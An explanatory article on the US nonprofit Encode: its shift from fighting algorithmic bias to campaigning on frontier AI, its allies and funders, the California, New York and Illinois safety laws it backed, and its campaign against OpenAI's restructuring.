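# Encode and its allies in AI safety and advocacy

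## What is Encode, and how did it become allied with AI safety groups?

Encode is a US nonprofit organisation that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. It was called Encode Justice until about 2024. It started as a volunteer youth movement against unfair algorithms in the courts. It now has about ten staff, most of them in Washington, and works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

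People who campaign on AI tend to start from one of two worries. Some work on present harms, which are already documented harms such as discrimination, surveillance, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children. Others work on catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or enormous damage from causes such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, a cyberattack or a system that escapes control. The most severe form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Encode began among civil-rights campaigners and later joined the people who worry about catastrophic risk.

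Encode counts three state laws on frontier models among its wins: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law requires third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety commitments or the law. In California Encode was a co-sponsor, an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps its author draft, negotiate and promote it. Encode also helps run a coalition against preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, and in 2025 it filed an amicus brief (arguments offered to a court by someone who is not a party) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It has done almost none of this alone. Its main allies are these:

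- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a nonpartisan advocacy organisation that lobbies for American leadership in AI and for protection against AI-related threats to national security.
- Economic Security Project campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power, and its lobbying affiliate, Economic Security California Action, formally co-sponsored the California bills.
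- The Secure AI Project promotes safety bills in state legislatures under Nick Beckstead, who, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), spent seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.
- The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- The Midas Project is a small watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their public promises.
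- Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group that works alongside Encode against preemption.

### Bail algorithms and the first partners

Revanur traces the organisation to an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The software was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones. She told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024) that a couple of years later she came across Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a very similar tool statewide. She and 20 or 30 other students contacted voters, wrote explanatory material and ran phone banks. Voters rejected the measure by about 13 points. Nobody can say how many votes the students changed, because the American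 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Human Rights Watch also opposed the measure, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* noted in 2021.

By then Encode had more than a dozen chapters. Members were working on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State, and they had lobbied Congress for a national ban on facial recognition. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts was organising school protests with them in support of a state ban. Volunteers also gave classroom talks on algorithmic bias. The group estimated that these talks reached more than 3,000 students in four months.

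Revanur advised the White House science office on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published in 2022. When the project stalled, she and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote an op-ed calling for its revival. She welcomed the finished Blueprint but told Drollette that it was unenforceable and that "regulations with real teeth" had to follow.

### ChatGPT and the change of focus

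In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Revanur explained why she changed her mind about the main danger of AI. In 2020 she expected society to hand more and more authority to AI that wasn't good enough. She thought people would overrate biased or unreliable systems and defer to them for the sake of efficiency. Now she fears that people underrate what AI can do and are failing to prepare for it. Both views involve humans gradually giving up control, but her estimate of AI's abilities has changed.

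She says friends tried to reason with her about more advanced AI but did not change her mind. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been.

Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, a newsletter from May 2023, gives an account that differs in detail. In it, the turning point was a New York Times article that February about a seductive, conniving chatbot. "We were somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI," Revanur said, and she called a new open letter "a marking point that we're pivoting." Encode and nine other youth organisations had sent the letter to congressional leaders and the White House, asking for more young people on AI oversight boards. According to *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* in The Williams Record, her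 college newspaper, she described a "growing tension" between present and longer-term risks, which the signatories had acknowledged in the letter.

The two accounts are broadly consistent. In both, the change came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and a chatbot caused it rather than a meeting with an AI safety group.

Not every chapter followed the founder's change of focus. In June 2024, the North Carolina chapter was still gathering student testimony about surveillance in schools and was planning a campaign on how surveillance affects immigrant communities, its members told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in the interview *Encode Justice NC* (2024).

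The account of Encode's founding has also changed. In *About Me*, an older personal page, Revanur described her activism as centred on fair AI, "especially within the criminal justice system." On its current staff page, Encode says she started the organisation when she realized that "strategic advocacy would be crucial to making AI go well", and doesn't mention bail. She also told 80,000 Hours that even in 2020 she thought AI was getting too little political attention, so the newer account isn't invented, but it reflects Encode's later focus.

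### The 2023 licensing letter

The alliance with people concerned about existential risk became public in October 2023, when Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to eight members of Congress. The two organisations asked for a federal licensing regime similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation of people's behaviour, as well as loss of control and help in making weapons of mass destruction. Scrutiny would be tiered, with the strictest for the most capable models, but the organisations did not propose where the tiers should fall. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to demonstrate that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and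 reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks.

A new federal body would run the regime. The organisations compared it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, and wanted its rules to apply before and after deployment and to be adaptable as the technology changed. The comparison is loose, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly steps in afterwards, with recalls and penalties. A regime that puts the burden of proof on the developer before release is closer to the way the United States approves medicines.

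Encode and the institute urged Congress to reject what they called a "false choice" between addressing documented present harms and possible future catastrophes. AI governance, they wrote, "is not zero-sum." This is persuasive for licensing, because a regulator that can refuse a licence over weapons risks can also refuse one over discrimination. It is less persuasive for legislators' time and advocates' staff, which are scarce, or for negotiations in which only half of a bill survives. The licensing proposal did not advance in Congress. The state laws that Encode later helped to pass require companies to disclose their safety practices and, in Illinois, to submit to audits, but none requires developers to seek permission.

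### AI 2030

The following May, Encode published a much broader programme, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). It sets out five demands for world leaders to meet by 2030, broken down into 22 calls to action. The five authors, all 22 or younger, released it shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul.

| Demand | Calls to action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | Labels on AI-generated content; disclosure of AI-generated political advertising; a way to opt out of embedded AI |
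| Protect fundamental rights and freedoms | 4 | Public impact assessments with independent audits; redress through a court or public agency |
| Secure our economic future | 3 | A global retraining fund; openness to a universal basic income |
| Ban fully automated weapons of destruction | 2 | A treaty against offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control |
| Cooperate for a safer today and tomorrow | 4 | A global authority to set safety standards and monitor computing hardware; an international research institute similar to CERN; national rules on evaluations and developer negligence |

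By this count, AI 2030 was still largely about trust, rights and work, which account for 16 of its 22 calls. There are fewer proposals aimed at preventing catastrophe, but they are far more ambitious than proposals such as labelling synthetic images. They include a global body with the power to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The text covers a wide range of issues, which helps explain its broad support. Its signatories include Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, who are all prominent in warning about loss of control. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, also signed. So did former Irish president Mary Robinson, economist Daron Acemoglu, actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt,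 and youth groups such as Design It For Us and Voters of Tomorrow, according to The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024*. However, someone who signs a list of 22 proposals may care about only a few of them and need not lobby for any.

Revanur wanted the agenda to do more than gather signatures, and in June 2024 she described it in Semafor's *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* as also "a to-do list for us by 2030". Parts of it have since become law. Encode helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and a provision in the defence act for 2025 that keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans. Encode's state-level work on frontier models grew out of the same agenda.

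### From volunteers to a small staff

Encode had 600 high school and college members in May 2023, nearly 900 that October and a thousand in May 2024. By the end of 2024 it had over 1,300 in 30 countries, according to New India Abroad's *Two Indian Americans make BBC 100 Women 2024 list* (2024). These are the organisation's own figures, and joining was easy. In North Carolina, for example, a student filled in a form. Revanur and colleagues nonetheless wrote in *AI 2030* that Encode, with its thousand members, "represents millions of young people across the globe."

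By 2026 Encode was calling itself "a small advocacy team". Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for the change. The first was that unpaid students could flood a congressional office with calls, but she found it very hard to turn those calls into political outcomes, so the effort no longer made sense. Encode had already hired the lobbyist Lea-Ann Tratten in 2024 for its campaign on SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, according to Chabria's 2025 Los Angeles Times column, *Tech bros hate this college student*.

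Her other reason was honesty. People's views on AI are so varied, and often so unformed, that she did not think she could claim to be "the voice of the people". She preferred to bring in groups that already had settled views, such as child-safety organisations and mothers who had lost children after they used AI companions, and let them speak for themselves. This position is hard to square with the "millions" of 2024, but it is more defensible. It also means that Encode needs allies who can speak publicly, because it no longer claims to speak for a generation.

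### Shared money and staff

Encode's early money came from philanthropies interested in technology and society. In May 2023 Revanur named the Omidyar Network, led by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, as the primary source. The network also co-founded the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology* (2023) announced a $2 million target for the fund, and Hopelab, another co-founder, lists Encode among the grantees. In its critical article of April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that recent tax filings showed grantmakers linked to Omidyar still funding Encode, but it gave no amounts.

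Funders concerned with catastrophic risk appear later in the record. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), dated 1 February 2025, announced a $250,000 grant from the institute for general support, meaning the money was not tied to a particular project. A larger sum followed from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $516,000 for Encode, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project had already been awarded an advance of $520,000 and was due to keep that larger amount.

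Of Encode's $516,000, the fund's "Freedom Track" panel recommended $504,000 and its "Fairness Track" panel recommended nothing. This split is probably not significant, even though Encode began with the issue of racial bias in bail software. The fairness panel recommended only $1.8 million of the round's $34 million, and the fund cautioned that evaluators had crossed between tracks so often that the distinction meant little.

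Encode also names the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance as supporters. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. OpenAI later used subpoenas to look for evidence of funding from Musk, and Revanur denied any affiliation with him beyond the amicus brief.

The dates count against the suspicion that AI safety funders bought Encode's change of focus. Revanur announced the pivot in May 2023, while Omidyar was her main funder, and signed the licensing letter some 15 months before the institute published its grant. Earlier payments could weaken this argument. Funding can also influence an organisation without changing its opinions, by affecting which projects get full-time staff, and the later grants may well have done this. Tallinn's support for three allies at once shows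 that he thought all three worth funding, but it is not evidence that he directs them.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and its senior policy counsel, Brian McGrail, both worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund before they joined Encode. They brought legal training and experience of AI policy to an organisation that students had built, and Calvin now leads its work in the states. Their earlier jobs do not bind them to the Fund's positions, but they do make it easier for the two organisations to contact each other.

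Lobbying records are better evidence of joint work than grants or CVs. The Examiner found that in Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in January 2026. By mid-March, they had together spent nearly $50,000 in the state to support one bill on AI safety plans.

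## How did Encode and its co-sponsors work on state AI safety bills?

In California, advocacy groups that co-sponsor a bill can sit in while legislators settle its wording, which such groups rarely do in other states. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was "in the room for a lot of those negotiations" over two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Wiener made most of the decisions, while the co-sponsors discussed concessions with him, recruited supporters and argued with industry over particular clauses.

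Encode also tries to influence what happens after a bill becomes law. Revanur wants the offices that enforce the California and New York laws to hire AI experts. She worries that states have less expertise than the federal government and weaker security for the sensitive information that AI companies send them.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made the developers of the largest models legally responsible for trying to prevent catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) covers the March 2024 draft, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or that performed about as well. A developer's main duties ran in this order:

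1. Before training, decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury.
2. If it could not rule them out, protect the model from theft and misuse, write and follow a safety protocol, and keep the ability to shut the model down completely.
3. After training, test the model's capabilities.
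4. Hold back the release if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model to cause critical harm.

Wiener amended the bill heavily. The version that reached the governor covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It kept the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and made developers hire outside auditors. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could fine its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

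The bill had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. A supporter's account of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on anonymous sources, suggests that the AI safety group provided technical expertise, the economic group had the idea for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and Encode represented young people. The groups' own statements support only some of this.

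The blogger only "imagined" that the Fund had supplied technical expertise, so that role is a guess. The Fund's own statement after the Assembly vote is more informative about its policy work. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, on "months of constructive engagement" with industry, academics and open-source developers.

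CalCompute fits Economic Security California Action better. The cluster would have given researchers, startups and community groups computing power that they could not otherwise afford. In her statement on the vote, the group's director, Teri Olle, talked about the "unchecked power" of large technology companies and didn't mention CalCompute, so her group's interest in the bill evidently went beyond the cluster.

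The description of Encode is the least accurate. Encode was still a youth organisation in 2024, but its main contribution to this bill was building a coalition of adults. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, did not mention young people in the same release. Revanur remembers recruiting labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill whom Astral Codex Ten quoted, wrote that Encode had brought in more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

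OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it, and Anthropic viewed the bill more favourably after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

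Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The blogger dismissed this as a pretext and claimed that nobody wanted tougher rules for small models. That goes a little too far, since the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar argument against SB 53 the next year and said it was consistent with their position on SB 1047. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. But they also asked for weaker penalties and fewer disclosures, so a bill covering more companies probably wouldn't have won them over.

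### SB 53 and its third co-sponsor

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency from AI developers, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53 the following month.

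In its press release on the amendments, Encode (2025) listed itself, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer one of them. Neither the release nor the Assembly committee's analysis gives a reason, and the Fund is also missing from the committee's long list of registered supporters. A group may stay off such a list because it is busy elsewhere, so the Fund's absence isn't evidence of a quarrel. The campaign kept some of the Fund's experience because Calvin had moved from the Fund to Encode.

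SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law sets no safety standard, so a company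 can comply by following an undemanding framework.

An earlier version was considerably stronger. The Assembly committee listed the concessions that Wiener made to opponents, including these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
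| Updating who the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

The audits were probably the biggest loss. Revanur called them "very central to the bill originally". Without them, the state depends largely on what companies and their employees choose to report. Dropping contractors made this worse, because many of the outsiders who test models for dangerous behaviour are contractors. The smaller penalty of $1 million is unlikely to trouble a large developer much, as it is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that meets the threshold.

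Revanur is proudest that SB 53 covers models that companies use internally. AI companies often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, or never release them, and a law covering only released products would miss this use. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Employees whose job is to manage these risks can also report dangers to the Attorney General. Revanur credits the co-sponsors with defending the provision against industry. That is plausible, because the trade groups' letter shows they were still objecting to the quarterly summaries in September. The idea was not only Encode's, since Newsom's working group had also called for oversight of internal use.

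CalCompute also survived, but only as a plan for a computing cluster. SB 53 created a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provided the money. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle said CalCompute "will democratize access to critical AI infrastructure," though that depends on later funding to build the cluster.

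### The coalition letter

On 24 September 2025, with SB 53 awaiting Newsom's decision, Encode (2025) and the youth group Design It For Us headed a letter from 23 organisations urging him to sign the bill. Comparing AI with social media, the groups wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media began, and that the companies behind it "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation". They argued that with rules like SB 53's, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, could have come forward years earlier and without fear.

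Most of the signatories worked on children's safety, youth or privacy. They included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Rights4Girls, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, the Young People's Alliance, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Tech Oversight California. The Midas Project also signed. The Future of Life Institute and several research groups concerned with existential risk had registered their support with the Assembly but did not sign this letter. The choice of signatories suited a governor who had already vetoed a bill whose supporters argued it would help prevent catastrophe.

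The comparison works better as an argument for transparency in general than as a description of SB 53. The harms these groups know best, such as addiction and self-harm, usually affect one child at a time. A law about incidents with more than 50 casualties does little to address them directly.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

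New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored, passed the legislature before SB 53 did but became law later in 2025. Encode says it "formally sponsored" SB 53 but only "helped pass" RAISE. The distinction is fair, since Revanur says groups outside California seldom get the inside role of a co-sponsor.

RAISE was tougher than SB 53 when it passed the legislature. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and the state could have fined them up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. The 72-hour deadline survived, but a requirement for independent audits was dropped. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiations under heavy industry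 influence.

Illinois then passed the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted version of the report. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could be an auditor and what an audit must include, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all recommended or asked for changes. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

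The Secure AI Project's part in this law is easier to document than Encode's. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the project's policy director, Scott Wisor, as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, but does not mention Encode. Encode says it helped pass the law and stood beside Pritzker at the signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, and their support probably helped, especially because OpenAI had opposed mandatory audits during the negotiations over SB 53.

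Wisor acknowledged the law's main weakness. A company could do everything in its framework, and an auditor could confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". The NYU centre adds that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit. If a company says only that it "may" consult outside experts, an auditor can hardly find that it failed to comply.

### Republican-led states

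Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied together in Nebraska and also promoted mandatory safety plans in Utah and Tennessee, where Republicans also control the legislatures. In all three states, the two groups registered lobbyists before Republican legislators introduced the bills. Economic Security California Action does not appear in the Washington Examiner's account of this work.

In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to State Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign in January 2026, days before he introduced a bill that both groups supported. It also commissioned a poll and used the results in mass text messages asking voters to pressure their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety, again with a favourable poll.

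The Examiner presents these bills as the work of outsiders with links to the left. The Secure AI Project replied that much of the interest came from elected officials themselves. The order of events doesn't show which account is right, because a legislator who was already planning a bill would also attract friendly lobbyists and donors. The events do show that Encode's methods had changed considerably since 2020, when its volunteers ran phone banks.

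### California's audit laws of 2026

Newsom signed two more California bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law.

OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Xinhua names none of SB 53's co-sponsors as a backer, so these laws shouldn't count as wins for Encode and its co-sponsors without better evidence. The laws set rules for who may audit but don't require anyone to be audited, so they don't restore the audit requirement that SB 53 lost. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy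 and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw them as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

### Was SB 53 a weak law in an easier year?

80,000 Hours asked Revanur about a sceptic's objection that a law like SB 53 might have passed without Encode. On this view, SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and by 2025 new reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had already made legislators more nervous about AI.

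Revanur accepted much of this and said that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory." But she argued that the work on SB 1047 had helped later. It had built a coalition and a relationship with Wiener's office, made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier models, and caught the attention of Newsom, who then set up the working group. The official record supports the last point, since Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report.

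This is good evidence that SB 1047 mattered but weaker evidence that Encode did, because Wiener and two other co-sponsors also worked on the bill. Encode's best claim to have changed the outcome is a narrower one, that a provision on internal use stayed in although industry wanted it removed. Revanur also conceded that SB 1047 may have done some harm by being too aggressive too soon. She said the word "liability" alone provoked a great deal of opposition.

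A weak law could also become the standard that other states copy. In response, Revanur points to Illinois, which passed its audit requirement even though California had failed to pass one. She thinks legislators elsewhere found it easier to act after seeing another state withstand the lobbying and its governor get the credit.

Illinois shows that a state could go further than California's law, but some in the industry tried to treat that law as the limit. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told Schweikert that Illinois's audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. New York's law had already ended up without audits. Revanur is probably right that SB 53 was about the strongest bill Newsom would have signed in 2025, and even she wants Congress to go further than any of the three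 states.

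## What has Encode done with The Midas Project and other critics of OpenAI?

While Encode was lobbying for state laws, it was also campaigning over who should control OpenAI. Its main allies in that campaign were lawyers, former OpenAI employees and The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded and ran as its only employee. They did some of this work jointly, but in other cases several groups criticised OpenAI separately at the same time.

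### OpenAI's plan and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the charitable purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but capped their profits and kept the nonprofit in full control.

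In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's nonprofit would have held shares in the new company and funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

American charity law requires a nonprofit's directors to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty for the public. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because the company is incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there. That December, Bonta's office cited clauses in OpenAI's founding documents under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to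 Make Good on Its Promises*.

The attorneys general could sue the nonprofit over how it managed OpenAI's business because the nonprofit directly controlled that business. Law professor Michael Dorff and lawyer Tyler Whitmer warned in Tech Policy Press that the restructuring could take this power away.

### Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and whose company xAI competes with it, had sued OpenAI and asked a federal court to block the restructuring before trial. Encode filed its amicus brief on 27 December 2024, though its press release gives the date as 29 December and Revanur later remembered it as early 2025. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring.

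Encode first argued from the public interest, which a judge may weigh when an order would affect people outside the case. It cited a statement, signed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that a judge did not have to believe in that risk, because algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses already gave the public a stake in AI safety.

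It then contrasted directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who had to put its mission first, with directors of a public benefit corporation, who would have to weigh the mission against profit and, under Delaware law, would owe the public no duty. Encode named two safeguards that could disappear. One was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The other was the board's power to "cancel all equity if needed for safety", which Altman had described in a 2022 text message.

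Encode's last argument was that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, since OpenAI itself had told investors that money might not matter much after AGI. This works only if OpenAI's predictions are right. Someone who expects less from AGI could value control of OpenAI like control of any other company. The argument about directors' duties is stronger because it rests on Delaware law, but it relies on the default rules, and a company can write stricter duties into its certificate of incorporation.

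Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but refused to block the restructuring. She called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She offered an early trial on that claim, citing the public interest at stake, and expected the rest of the case to take until 2027 or 2028. Her reason for the early trial resembles Encode's first argument, but Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief, so Encode can't claim much credit.

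### Not For Private Gain

The next campaign did not depend on Musk. On 17 April 2025 a group called Not For Private Gain wrote to Bonta and Jennings. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the letter's main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Whitmer, who had been Encode's lawyer for the amicus brief and ran Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Encode's claim to have co-led the effort is therefore fair.

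More than 30 people signed, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Several signatories already had links to Encode. Stuart Russell, Margaret Mitchell and Daniel Kokotajlo had endorsed *AI 2030*, and Marc Rotenberg had written an op-ed with Revanur. The Midas Project did not sign. Hinton said he was glad to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

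Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, whatever the nonprofit received in return. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI's main defence was that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. The group replied that the founders had deliberately accepted this disadvantage. It also argued that the main reason to want OpenAI, rather than a rival, to build AGI was its duty to the public, so giving up that duty to build AGI first made little sense.

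This is a good answer, but it doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's founders also believed that they had to stay at the forefront of AI to influence how it developed, and staying there takes a lot of money. Obsolete reported that OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October, and that investors could ask for most of it back if the restructuring missed its deadlines. If the company had run out of money, a nonprofit with full control of it might not have protected the public very well either.

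On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman said OpenAI made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general, Fortune (2025) reported.

A week later Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean very little. Even if the nonprofit could choose and fire the new company's directors, any director would have to balance profit against the mission. Only significant shareholders could sue to enforce the public benefit, and no such suit had been reported in the decade since Delaware passed its law. The group asked for a founding certificate that put the mission first, along with either strong powers for the nonprofit board or another independent enforcer. Nathan Calvin signed the letter for Encode.

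In a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, OpenAI (2025) said its mission had "remained its North Star" and that it had changed its structure to pursue the mission against for-profit competitors.

### EyesOnOpenAI and The Midas Project

EyesOnOpenAI is a separate coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, associated with the San Francisco Foundation. Its members had petitioned Bonta earlier that April, before the coalition took its name. They mainly wanted the nonprofit to receive the full value of what it was giving up and to become truly independent. Not For Private Gain instead demanded that the nonprofit not sell control at any price.

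The Midas Project's largest work on the restructuring was The OpenAI Files, which it published on 18 June 2025 with another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project. The roughly 50-page report draws on hundreds of sources. Fortune (2025) said it questioned both OpenAI's leadership and its commitment to safety. The two watchdogs said the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations (The Tech Oversight Project, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Encode was not an author, although Not For Private Gain later cited the Files on possible conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors.

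The clearest joint project of Encode and The Midas Project was an open letter of 4 August 2025 asking OpenAI to be more transparent. Encode (2025) says that The Midas Project, EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain organised it together. Its seven questions covered subjects such as profit caps, directors' financial interests and who would control AGI. More than 100 people and groups signed, including Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI staff. The organisers otherwise ran separate campaigns.

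### The subpoenas

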